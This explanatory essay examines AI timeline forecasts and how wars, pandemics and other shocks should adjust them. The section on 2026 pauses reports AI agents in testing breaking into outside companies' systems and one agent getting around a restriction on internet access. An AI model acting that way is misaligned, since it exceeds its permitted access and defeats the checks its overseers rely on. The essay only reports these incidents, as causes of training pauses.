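The AI Futures Project defends intuitive adjustment by arguing that a model can include only a few of the relevant considerations. For example, there are many arguments for and against the view that current methods lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning after training, but no agreed way to put them into an equation. Someone has to weigh those arguments and decide how far to trust the model. Kokotajlo says his intuitions have worked fairly well, citing *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions he made almost entirely by intuition. Lifland says he is glad he distrusted the 2025 model, because by the end of that year his forecast of 2030 looked better to him than the model's December 2028.

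The group's best guess is that extrapolating measured trends has a better historical record than intuition alone. In December 2025, Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he moved his forecast towards the model's later dates. He soon returned to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

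The best-known critic of the 2025 forecast is a physicist who writes as titotal. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal's main complaint that a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, arguing that precise dates would only make people overconfident, and instead recommended plans that would work however AI develops.

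The group replied that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that it used other evidence itself. It conceded that a graph it had circulated was not typical of the model's runs, and that its forecast for RE-Bench did not fit well with its forecast for task lengths. It also dropped one of its arguments for accelerating progress and awarded titotal $500 for the corrections.

The reply reasonably defends using judgement, but the final date still depends on the part of the forecast that outsiders can check least. Titotal had left the all-things-considered figures out of the critique because the forecasters had published nothing about how they reached them. Nobody can check an unstated allowance for geopolitics for errors the way a physicist can check a doubling time.

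The argument for relying on intuition is also weaker for shocks than for flaws in a model. Forecasters cannot list mistakes they have not noticed, so they can only make a rough allowance for them. But wars and pandemics have a historical record, so a forecaster can estimate their yearly probability and the delay they would cause, however uncertain those estimates are. If Lifland had allowed four months for a war over Taiwan, a reader who thought such a war twice as likely could have changed the allowance to eight.

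### The update of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, and five days later Lifland and colleagues made their forecast dates much earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the 80% applies to the logarithm of the speedup, the result is 2^0.8 = 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three.

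They then extended several recent trends to estimate when AI could replace a company's whole research staff, a level they call a superhuman AI researcher. A straight line through AI's skill at choosing research directions reached that level in July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated pointed to late 2027, and its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and a somewhat later date when they also required slower progress in May.

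The new report forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Lifland said his median for the superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030, so the new date is about three years earlier. In the group's model, AI automates coding before it automates research, so if the new dates are right, the 2025 model's dates of 2027 and 2028 were closer to the truth than his adjusted date of 2030.

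The evidence behind this change is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying competitors could use it. Co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Naam adds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict.

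The condition in this update is narrower than the one in August. It excludes a substantial deliberate slowdown but does not mention wars, crashes or supply chains. The update may have been meant to keep the broader condition, but this is not clear from the wording.

Excluding a deliberate slowdown makes sense. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to pause or slow the most advanced AI work, and people deciding whether to do that need to know what will happen if they don't. This reasoning doesn't apply to wars or pandemics. Excluding them makes a forecast simpler, but regulators don't choose whether a pandemic happens, so for planning they need a date that accounts for the chance of one.

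### Pauses that broke the assumption

The April 2025 forecast excluded a self-imposed slowdown, but one happened in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), reports that the pause in training aimed at products lasted two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

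OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards, but gave no date. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

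These accounts give the lengths of the August pauses, but not how much they delayed any milestone. A two-week halt to part of a company's training might delay a milestone by two weeks, or by less if researchers use the time for other work. The delay could be longer if new safeguards slow everything that follows. The September pause had no announced end, so its effect is even harder to estimate. METR published its figure of twice the historical pace at Anthropic more than two months after Anthropic described its own pause, so that pause evidently did not halt progress there for long. But METR's figure doesn't measure how fast the company would have moved without the pause.

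The pauses also show the problem with conditions that have no threshold. On a literal reading, "no self-imposed slowdown" failed in August 2026 and the April 2025 forecast no longer applies, but a more generous reading would treat two weeks as too short to count. If no superhuman coder has appeared by 2030, defenders and critics of the forecast could disagree about whether the pauses excuse the miss. A condition such as "no halt of three months or more at the leading company" would have avoided this dispute.

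The pauses also depended on AI progress. The companies stopped because the agents had become capable enough to break into other companies' systems. If more capable AI causes more serious incidents, pauses will become more common as the milestones get closer, and a constant annual hazard rate estimated from quieter years would be too low.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Forecasts from surveys of researchers are also conditional on nothing going badly wrong. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The question defined high-level machine intelligence as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than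 human workers". Respondents were to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years after the 50% date for every task, even though occupations consist largely of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. The AI Futures Project mentions this result when explaining why it does not simply defer to experts.

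The wording of the question also affects the dates. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. People who are given the year tend to put the milestone later. The published dates combine both groups' answers.

Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Respondents asked about occupations, who gave a later date, were free to allow for wars and other disasters, which might explain part of the gap. They had also just answered questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. How much of the gap disasters could explain depends on how far a plausible risk of disaster moves the 2047 date.

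### Turning 2047 into an unconditional date

A rough conversion needs the shape of the forecast, the hazard of a shock and the length of the delay it causes. The survey's combined forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year if the rise is steady, and the same rate can be used for the years just after. The conversion also assumes that a shock before the technology arrives delays it by a fixed number of years, and that this happens at most once.

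With a ten-year delay, a machine due in 2035 still arrives by 2047 even if a war comes first. Only arrivals due between 2037 and 2047 can miss the date. For each of those years, the loss is the two points due that year multiplied by the chance that a shock has come by then. Counting from 2023, the results are:

| Annual hazard | Delay from a shock | Chance by 2047 | 50% date moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
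| 2% | 5 years | 46.5% | 1.9 years |
| 2% | 10 years | 43.6% | 3.7 years |
| 4% | 5 years | 44.2% | 3.2 years |
| 4% | 10 years | 39.3% | 6.4 years |

A ten-year delay moves the 2047 date to about 2051 at the lower hazard and about 2053 at the higher one. The shifts would be larger if the curve flattened after 2047, because regaining the lost points would take longer. But even the largest shift in the table is less than a tenth of the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, so most of that gap must come from something else, probably the way people respond to the two questions.

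The same hazards hardly affect near dates. In August 2026, Halstead's median date for the automated coder was January 2029, and he put another ten percentage points of probability on the year after that date. A ten-year delay at a 2% hazard moves his median later by about a month and a half, and at a 4% hazard by three months. The coding error in the 2025 forecast had a larger effect than either.

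### A panel with a different condition

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

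The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), not 50%. Combining medians only approximates the panel's view, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If arrival becomes less likely each year after 2050, that happens no later than about 2062.

A war that delayed AGI from 2045 to 2060 would still satisfy this condition, because AGI would arrive before 2100. The condition excludes only futures in which AGI does not arrive by then, whether because of a disaster or because the technology proves too difficult. The experts could therefore have already allowed for wars and crashes in their median of 2050, and applying a separate hazard to it might count the same wars twice. The AI Impacts estimate of 2047 does need the correction, because respondents were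 told to exclude such shocks.

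## Seven forecasters' probabilities for the disasters of the next decade

A forecaster needs probabilities for wars and pandemics to adjust a date such as 2047 that was forecast without them. In 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety published estimates for sixteen kinds of catastrophe, from war to alien invasion. Lifland was one of the seven, so he had already helped estimate the probabilities of several shocks that his 2025 AI forecast excluded.

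For each cause, the question was whether it would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. These are some of the results:

| Cause | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| "The unexpected" | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| Third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |
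| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05% to 3% |
| Financial crisis | 0.59% | 0.2% to 2% |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066% to 0.71% |

The ranges for volcanoes and solar storms come from a calculation, while those for the other causes run from the lowest individual answer to the highest. The causes overlap, so if an army used an AI-invented biological weapon in a world war, the event would count in three categories. A timeline forecaster therefore can't treat each row as a separate risk and multiply them all into a forecast.

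The exercise was fairly quick. Each pooled figure comes with only three to six individual answers, and a commenter on the forum version, *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, called the exercise "pretty casual".

### Pooling the answers on war

Samotsvety combined the individual answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The text lists five answers for war:

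| Answer | Odds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.250 |
| 20% | 0.250 |
| 40% | 0.667 |
| 25% | 0.333 |
| 21.5% | 0.274 |

Multiplying the five odds gives 0.0038. The fifth root of that is 0.328, and converting back to a probability gives 0.328/1.328 = 24.7%, which Samotsvety rounds to 25%. A plain average of the five probabilities is 25.3%, so the method hardly matters here.

The summary table gives lower pooled probabilities than the answers listed in the text. It gives 23% for war and 12% for a third world war, although the text's four answers on a world war (10, 10, 40 and 12%) pool to 15%. The table's ranges also start lower, at 18% instead of 20% for war and at 5% instead of 10% for a world war. Adding an answer of 18% to the text's list for war lowers the pool to 23.5%, and adding 5% to the list for a world war lowers it to 12.5%. The text most likely leaves out one low answer on each question.

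The forecasters reached their estimates in different ways. One started from two world wars in a century, which implies 18% a decade. Another put 20% on a war between China and Taiwan and 5% on anything else. The 21.5% estimate comes from records of war deaths between 1400 and 2000.

Samotsvety's 23% chance over ten years is equivalent to 2.6% a year, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40% over twenty years to 2.5%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures describe different events. Samotsvety's threshold is high enough to exclude the war in Ukraine, which one forecaster put at about 200,000 deaths over two years.

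There were four pandemics in the past hundred years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. That gives a base rate of 4% a year, or a 33.5% chance of at least one in a decade. The forecasters' pooled estimate was lower, at 22%. Better medicine was a reason to go below the base rate, and public resistance to restrictions after COVID-19 a reason to go above it. The hundred-year window just misses the Spanish flu, and starting it in 1918 would raise the base rate to 38% a decade.

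### Four base rates for one solar storm

The usual reference for a severe solar storm is the Carrington event of 1859, which disturbed the Earth's magnetic field and spread auroras as far south as Havana. A repeat could damage satellites and power grids. Samotsvety set out several ways to estimate the chance of a storm at least as strong within a decade:

| Method | Evidence | Chance per decade |
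|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value fit | Strength of storms since 1957 | 0.7% |
| Time since the last event | 165 years without a repeat | 4.1% |
| Longer record | About 150 years of magnetic data | 6.4% |
| Laplace's rule | One event in 165 years | 11.3% |

An extreme-value fit uses the pattern among moderately large events to estimate the chance of a larger one. The far end of almost any distribution resembles one of a small family of curves, so an analyst finds the curve that best fits the largest observed events and extends it. The 0.7% comes from Roodman (2017), *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*. The strongest storm in his data, from 1989, measured 589 nanotesla, a unit of magnetic field strength. Estimates for the 1859 storm are around 850, so the curve has to extend well beyond the data.

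The shape of the curve matters a lot that far out. Suppose half of all storms fall between 100 and 200 nanotesla. On an exponential curve, the share of stronger storms halves with every further 100 nanotesla, so 0.8% of storms exceed 800. On a power law, the share halves each time the strength doubles, so 12.5% do. In an earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy, Roodman used a power law to estimate a 17.6% chance per decade of a Carrington-size storm. A more flexible curve, which fitted the biggest storms better, gave 0.33% on the same data. The astronomer Peter Riley's widely reported estimate of 12% also assumed a power law.

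Roodman later raised his estimate from 0.33% to 0.7% to correct for the small number of large storms, and he widened the 95% confidence interval to between 0% and 11.6%. He had tested several methods of building such intervals on millions of simulated data sets. The intervals from the method he chose contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with 85% to 90% for most of the others. This is evidence that the method is well calibrated, but only if the sun behaves like the simulations.

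Estimating from the time since the last event requires no data on smaller storms. If the present is not a special point in the gap between two great storms, we are as likely to be in the first half of that gap as in the second. The next great storm then has an even chance of coming within 165 years, the time that has passed since the last one. If the hazard is constant, the probability is 0.42% a year, or 4.1% a decade.

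To extend the record further back, scientists have to reconstruct older storms from cruder measurements. Chapman et al. (2020) used a magnetic index that covers 14 solar cycles of about 11 years each, while the better index covers only five. They found that a storm of about 809 nanotesla should occur in one year out of 151, which matches the rate Samotsvety used to get 6.4% a decade. The uncertainty range for the storm's size is 663 to 955 nanotesla, so the storm may be noticeably weaker or stronger than the Carrington event.

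Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of an event in the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2), where S is the number of times it has happened in T trials. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so an event that has never happened doesn't get a probability of zero. One storm in 165 years gives a probability of 2/167, or 1.2%, a year and 11.3% a decade.

That figure is too high, for a reason that Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, explain. A record that starts in 1859 because a great storm happened in 1859 was certain to contain at least one storm. The storm that opens the record therefore carries no information about how often such storms happen, and a forecaster shouldn't count it. (Stretching the pandemic count back to 1918 to take in the Spanish flu would introduce the same error.)

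Sevilla and Erdil also show that Laplace's rule gives different probabilities for different units of time. After ten years without an earthquake, the chance of another ten quiet years is 67% if a trial is a decade and 52% if a trial is a year. They replace the rule with a formula that gives the same probability in any unit. For a record that starts with an event, the chance of no further event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). Here T is 165 and S is 1, so the chance of another Carrington storm within ten years is 1 − 165/175 = 5.7%.

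Their formula gives an even chance of a storm over the next 165 years, as the time-since-last-event method does. It gives more than 4.1% for the first decade because it treats the hazard as unknown. If the true hazard is high, a storm will probably come early, and each quiet decade is evidence that the hazard is low.

Their version still includes an imaginary success, which is a problem when an event has never happened and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same criticism of the original rule, which gives any new event a 50% chance of happening in the first period.

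With the correction, three of the methods give between 4% and 6.5%. The extreme-value fit gives a far lower 0.7%, but its interval of 0 to 11.6% includes all the others. Samotsvety preferred the higher figures and settled on about 7%. It would be a flawed objection to the 0.7% estimate that it implies only an 11% chance of a Carrington-size storm in the past 165 years, when one did occur. Those 165 years are counted from the storm itself, which is also the flaw in the uncorrected Laplace estimate.

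Solar physicists disagree similarly. *Solar extreme events* (2015) notes that Riley estimated a probability of 12% per decade, while a separate assessment of essentially the same information gave 3%. Estimates are closer for storms like the one in 1989, which instruments recorded. Three of the studies listed in *Extreme solar events* (2022) put the average wait for such a storm at 60 to 100 years.

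Samotsvety was less certain about how deadly a storm would be than about how likely one was. To estimate the chance of a storm causing a million deaths, it multiplied the probability of a storm, 4.1% to 11.3%, by the probability that a storm would kill that many people, 0.01% to 10%. The first range spans a factor of about three, and the second spans a factor of a thousand. The published result matches a calculation that treats each range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If Samotsvety used that method, the 0.2% in the table is the mean, and the median is about 0.02%. The mean is ten times higher because it mostly reflects the small chance that such storms are very deadly.

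### Volcanoes: the effect of a longer calculation

Samotsvety judged that three to ten volcanic eruptions in the past 2,000 years would each kill a million people if they happened today, which gives a probability of 1.5% to 5% per decade. A second estimate, based on the 1815 eruption of Tambora and a 10% to 50% chance that a repeat would kill that many, was 0.47% to 2.35%.

The group then estimated the risk separately for each size of eruption. Eruptions of magnitude 6 on the standard scale happen every 50 to 100 years, but only about 1% of land is urban enough for a very large death toll, and people can often leave in time. Eruptions of magnitude 7 happen every 500 to 1,000 years, and the group gave each a 5% to 30% chance of killing a million people through wider disruption. Together these gave a probability of 0.094% to 0.48% per decade, which Samotsvety describes as 5 to 35 times smaller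 than its first estimate.

The group found an error in its shorter calculation while doing the longer one. After working out how rarely a large eruption happens near a large city, it no longer believed that ten past eruptions would have been deadly enough, and lowered the count to between zero and four. But most of the remaining risk came from the group's estimate of 5% to 30% for disruption, which was a guess. The group did not fully adopt the new result, and gave a final range of 0.2% to 2%. The 1% in the table is twice the top of the longer calculation's range.

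Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is far lower, at about 0.001% a decade, but it probably covers only supervolcanoes, at magnitude 8 and above.

### The unexpected

The forecasters gave a 21% chance that something not on their list would kill a million people in a year, almost as high as their figure for war. They had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong, and one of them was worried that the probability left over was still so large. Another suggested checking the figure by counting past catastrophes that would have surprised people at the time, but the write-up doesn't include such a count.

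Despite its name, the category includes disasters that the group thought of but did not forecast separately, among them famine, nuclear war and large regional conflicts. Part of the 21% therefore covers familiar disasters such as famine, which killed millions in several years of the twentieth century. Part of it overlaps with the first row, because a nuclear war would also count as a war.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had no factor for unlisted disasters. The hard part of adding one is estimating how likely such a disaster is to delay AI, which depends on the disaster. For a forecast that starts at 50%, a 21% risk of an unlisted disaster lowers the result to 49% if one in ten such disasters derails AI development, and to 45% if half of them do.

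### Disagreement about AI

The six answers on AI were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40%. One forecaster reached 40% by combining a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Another said they wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

Because the answers are so far apart, the combined estimate depends heavily on the pooling method. Pooling by the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.7%, while the plain average is 17.3%. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 1%, it would have dropped to 6.8%, while the average would barely have moved.

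That sensitivity is useful if the low forecaster knows something the others don't, but harmful if that forecaster is just overconfident. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, using the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. If one of them is right and nobody can tell which, the chance is the average, 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The forecasters here disagreed partly about whether superintelligence would arrive at all, which looks more like a choice between rival views than separate pieces of evidence. This favours the average or, better still, reporting the answers separately.

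Neither figure is suitable as the probability of a shock in an AI timeline. In the worked answer, 28 of the 40 percentage points come from futures where superintelligence has already arrived, and deaths that follow its arrival can't delay it.

The war estimates have a milder version of this problem. One forecaster put the chance of a war that kills a million people in a year at about 60% with superintelligence and 25% without it, for a total near 40%. A timeline forecaster needs the risk of war before superintelligence arrives, which is closer to 25%. Replacing that forecaster's total with 25% lowers the five-person pooled estimate from 24.7% to 22.2%.

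### Financial crises that kill nobody

The 0.59% for a financial crisis is the chance that one directly kills a million people in a year, not the chance that one occurs. Even severe slumps rarely kill that many. One forecaster found that life expectancy in the United States may have risen during the Great Depression. The collapse of the Soviet Union led to an estimated three million excess deaths in Russia, but over ten years, which averages about 300,000 a year.

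Another forecaster gave 15% to any financial crisis and 2% to one with enough deaths. Even the 15% may be the wrong figure to use here, because that forecaster was thinking mainly of hyperinflation. A fall in share prices could stop companies from building data centers without any hyperinflation, and the frequency of such crashes has to be estimated separately. If a forecast is 50% and half of all crises cause derailment, a 0.59% risk of a crisis lowers the forecast by 0.15 percentage points, and a 15% risk lowers it by 3.75.

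### From deaths to delay

A timeline forecaster who wanted to reuse the exercise would have to change the threshold. One participant put 15% on a conflict between China and Taiwan and thought about 40% of such conflicts would kill a million people in a year, so only 6% counts towards the war estimate. The other 9% covers smaller wars that could still close the chip factories. A civil war that killed that many people would count in full, even in a country with no part in the chip industry. HIV/AIDS passes the threshold for pandemics, although it did not shut down factories.

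A more suitable question would be about the supply of inputs to AI development, such as the chance that some event halves the supply of new AI chips for at least a year, or halves investment in data centers for two. The choice of threshold can change an answer a lot. For a US civil war, one forecaster started with a base rate of about 3% per decade and lowered it to 0.5% because the threshold of a million deaths in a year is so high.

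The forecaster would still need a delay probability, and the exercise gives no basis for estimating one. Suppose a forecast of 50% over ten years, with war as the only shock. With Samotsvety's 23% probability of war, the forecast falls to 47.1% if the delay probability is 25% and to 41.4% if it is 75%. Using the text's 25% probability of war instead of the table's 23% lowers the second figure to 40.6%. The mismatch between the table and the text therefore changes the result by less than one percentage point, while the choice between these two delay probabilities changes it by almost six.

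## Major war: how likely it is and what it would do to AI progress

The Samotsvety forecasters based their estimates of war on different historical periods. Scholars of war also disagree about which period to use, and about whether the world has become more peaceful since 1945. If it has, a base rate that includes the early twentieth century is too high for a forecast of the next fifteen years.

### Choices behind a base rate

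The estimated rate of great-power war depends partly on which states count as great powers. Every list includes the two world wars, which alone give a rate of 1.6% a year over the 126 years from 1900 to 2025. A researcher who counts Japan in 1904 and China in 1950 as great powers would add the Russo-Japanese War and the Korean War. That doubles the rate to 3.2% and raises the estimated chance of at least one such war in the next fifteen years from 21% to 38%.

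The choice of period can matter even more. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 in the standard Correlates of War data set. He called a war large if at least 26,625 people died in battle, as happened in about a quarter of them. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003.

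The size threshold matters because wars differ so much in size. The smallest in the data killed 1,000 people in battle, the minimum for inclusion, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) finds that the sizes of wars above about 7,000 deaths fit a power law. The chance that a war exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power 0.53, so wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. On this curve, roughly one large war in thirty reaches the size of the Second World War.

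Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Clauset illustrates it by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could meet a great many short people before meeting a giant. Similarly, we can infer little about the chance of another giant war from a few decades without one.

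### Whether the risk fell after 1945

Clauset tested whether the decades after 1940 were unusually peaceful. His reference model goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who argued that wars start at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars in his data and gave each a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. He repeated this many times to simulate histories in which the risk never changes.

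In 62% of these histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. In 11%, there was a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars in 27 years or less. Clauset concluded that neither period is strong evidence of a change in the underlying risk. He estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

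The 62% is the chance of such a stretch appearing anywhere in 181 years of history. A defender of the decline theory could reply that the years after 1945 deserve a separate test because nuclear weapons had just appeared. If large wars began at random at the average rate for the whole record, the chance of five or fewer in one particular 64-year period would be about 15%. That makes the peace more surprising, but not enough to rule out luck.

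The test is also weak evidence against a moderate decline. The observed rate of large wars halved after 1940, and the data fit a true halving well but not a much bigger fall. If the true rate had dropped to a tenth of its average, the chance of seeing five or more large wars by 2003 would be about 0.2%. This limit on the decline applies to the overall rate of wars with more than 26,625 deaths. Wars on the scale of the Second World War are too rare for the data to show whether their rate has changed.

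The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached similar conclusions in *Only the Dead* (2019), which measures how often states start conflicts and how deadly the resulting wars are. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) reports that, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, the median rate of starting conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. In a summary that Zeringue (2019) published, Braumoeller calls this recent fall real but exceptional. The Mershon Center at his university reports that he found any apparent decline in deadliness to be within the normal range of variation.

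Braumoeller attributes the changes to international orders, which are groups of states that accept common security rules under one or more major powers. According to a review in Law & Liberty, such orders make war less likely between members and more likely between members and outsiders. If this is right, a world average could be a poor guide to the risk of war between two particular states, such as China and the United States.

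Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled data on 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years. Many of the death tolls are unreliable, so they repeated the analysis with randomly chosen conflicts removed and with different estimates for each war. The distribution of death tolls kept its heavy tail in over 99% of the trials. They also estimate that, for the larger wars, the true average death toll is about twice the average in the historical sample, because the sample is unlikely to include the worst events that the distribution allows.

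The case for a lasting decline in war rests partly on explanations for the decline. In a 1986 essay, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since 1945 the "long peace" and credited nuclear weapons, spy satellites and a stable balance between two superpowers. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argued that violence of most kinds has fallen over centuries. Supporters also cite democracy, trade, alliances and international organisations, none of which are included in a model that draws war sizes at random.

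The case that war has declined also rests on death rates. *Apparent decline of war* reports that battle deaths per year fell by more than 90% after the late 1940s. PoliSciData summarises a study that used revised death estimates for 1900 to 2002 and found that a person's risk of dying in battle fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. The study also criticises the Correlates of War death figures because the series for different kinds of conflict are not comparable. Clauset avoids part of this problem by using only wars between states.

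These findings conflict less than they seem to. A few giant wars account for most war deaths, so yearly deaths can fall by 90% just because no giant war has happened recently. Each person's risk also falls as population grows, if the number and size of wars stay the same. That risk is a reasonable way to judge whether life has become safer, but an AI forecaster needs to know whether a war will happen, because a war that closes a chip factory has the same effect on AI progress whatever the world's population.

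Conflicts may also cluster in time rather than occur at a constant rate. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law. An average over two centuries would then understate the risk soon after a conflict and overstate it after a long quiet spell.

### Two base rates for the next fifteen years

Cirillo and Taleb give the average gap between wars with death tolls above several thresholds, using both the raw number of deaths and that number scaled up in proportion to the growth in world population since the war. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world had about 240 million, so its scaled toll is about 390 million, more than that of the Second World War.

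The chances in this table assume a constant annual hazard equal to one divided by the average gap:

| Deaths in the war | Average gap, raw | Chance in 15 years | Average gap, scaled | Chance in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34 years | 36% | 13 years | 69% |
| 5 million | 93 years | 15% | 35 years | 35% |
| 10 million | 133 years | 11% | 52 years | 25% |
| 50 million | 346 years | 4% | 104 years | 13% |

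Both counts are defensible. The raw count probably understates today's risk because it averages over centuries in which the world had too few people for a war with five million deaths to be common. The scaled count may overstate the risk because it assumes that wars grow in proportion to population, and Clauset finds little evidence that they do.

If an AI forecast starts at 50% and half of such wars would derail AI progress, a 15% chance of war lowers the forecast to about 46%, and a 35% chance lowers it to about 41%. The reduction more than doubles, from under four points to almost nine, even though there is no disagreement about what happened in the past.

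Both numbers, like Samotsvety's, depend on death counts, which are a poor guide to how many chips would be lost. The 565 conflicts also include civil wars and killings by dictatorships. For these reasons, forecasters often estimate the Taiwan risk directly.

### Current forecasts for Taiwan

On Metaculus, the user casens (2022) asked *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* A comment on Manifold, a market where people bet play money, quotes the test for a similar Metaculus question. At least 1,000 Chinese military personnel must have deployed to Taiwan to put the main island under Beijing's rule. "By" a year means before 1 January of that year. The combined forecast changed a lot within twelve months:

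| Date of forecast | By 2026 | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | – | 20% | 28% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| November 2025 | 0.4% | 10% | – | – |

Between July and November 2025, the forecast for 2028 fell from 20% to 10%. At a constant hazard, four months without a major war would have lowered it only to about 18%, so most of the fall came from forecasters changing their minds. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the forecast for 2035 had risen by 13 points. These swings suggest that evidence constrains the forecasts only loosely.

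*Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, cites a forecast from about 800 people that puts the chance of an invasion within ten years at 37%, while McGuire's own estimate is 25%. These figures are equivalent to 4.5% and 2.8% a year, or 50% and 35% over fifteen years if the annual risk stays constant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had derived a 36% chance over the same length of time from superforecasters in 2021.

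Manifold's market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% by May 2026. Reports from officials point to a low risk in the next year or so. Volný's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* reports that current and former US officials who spoke to Reuters at the start of October 2026 see an invasion before 2028 as less and less likely. Corruption purges have left China's top military commission with two functioning members out of seven. The United States judged in its public threat assessment of March 2026 that China's leaders were not planning to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification.

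The officials also warned that China may resort to force in 2028 or later if the governing party wins Taiwan's presidential election that year, according to Babel's *Reuters*, a summary of the same reporting. The risk of war may therefore be low now and higher towards the end of the decade. In that case, a war would be unlikely to interrupt AI that arrives in 2027, but it could still delay AI that would otherwise arrive in the 2030s.

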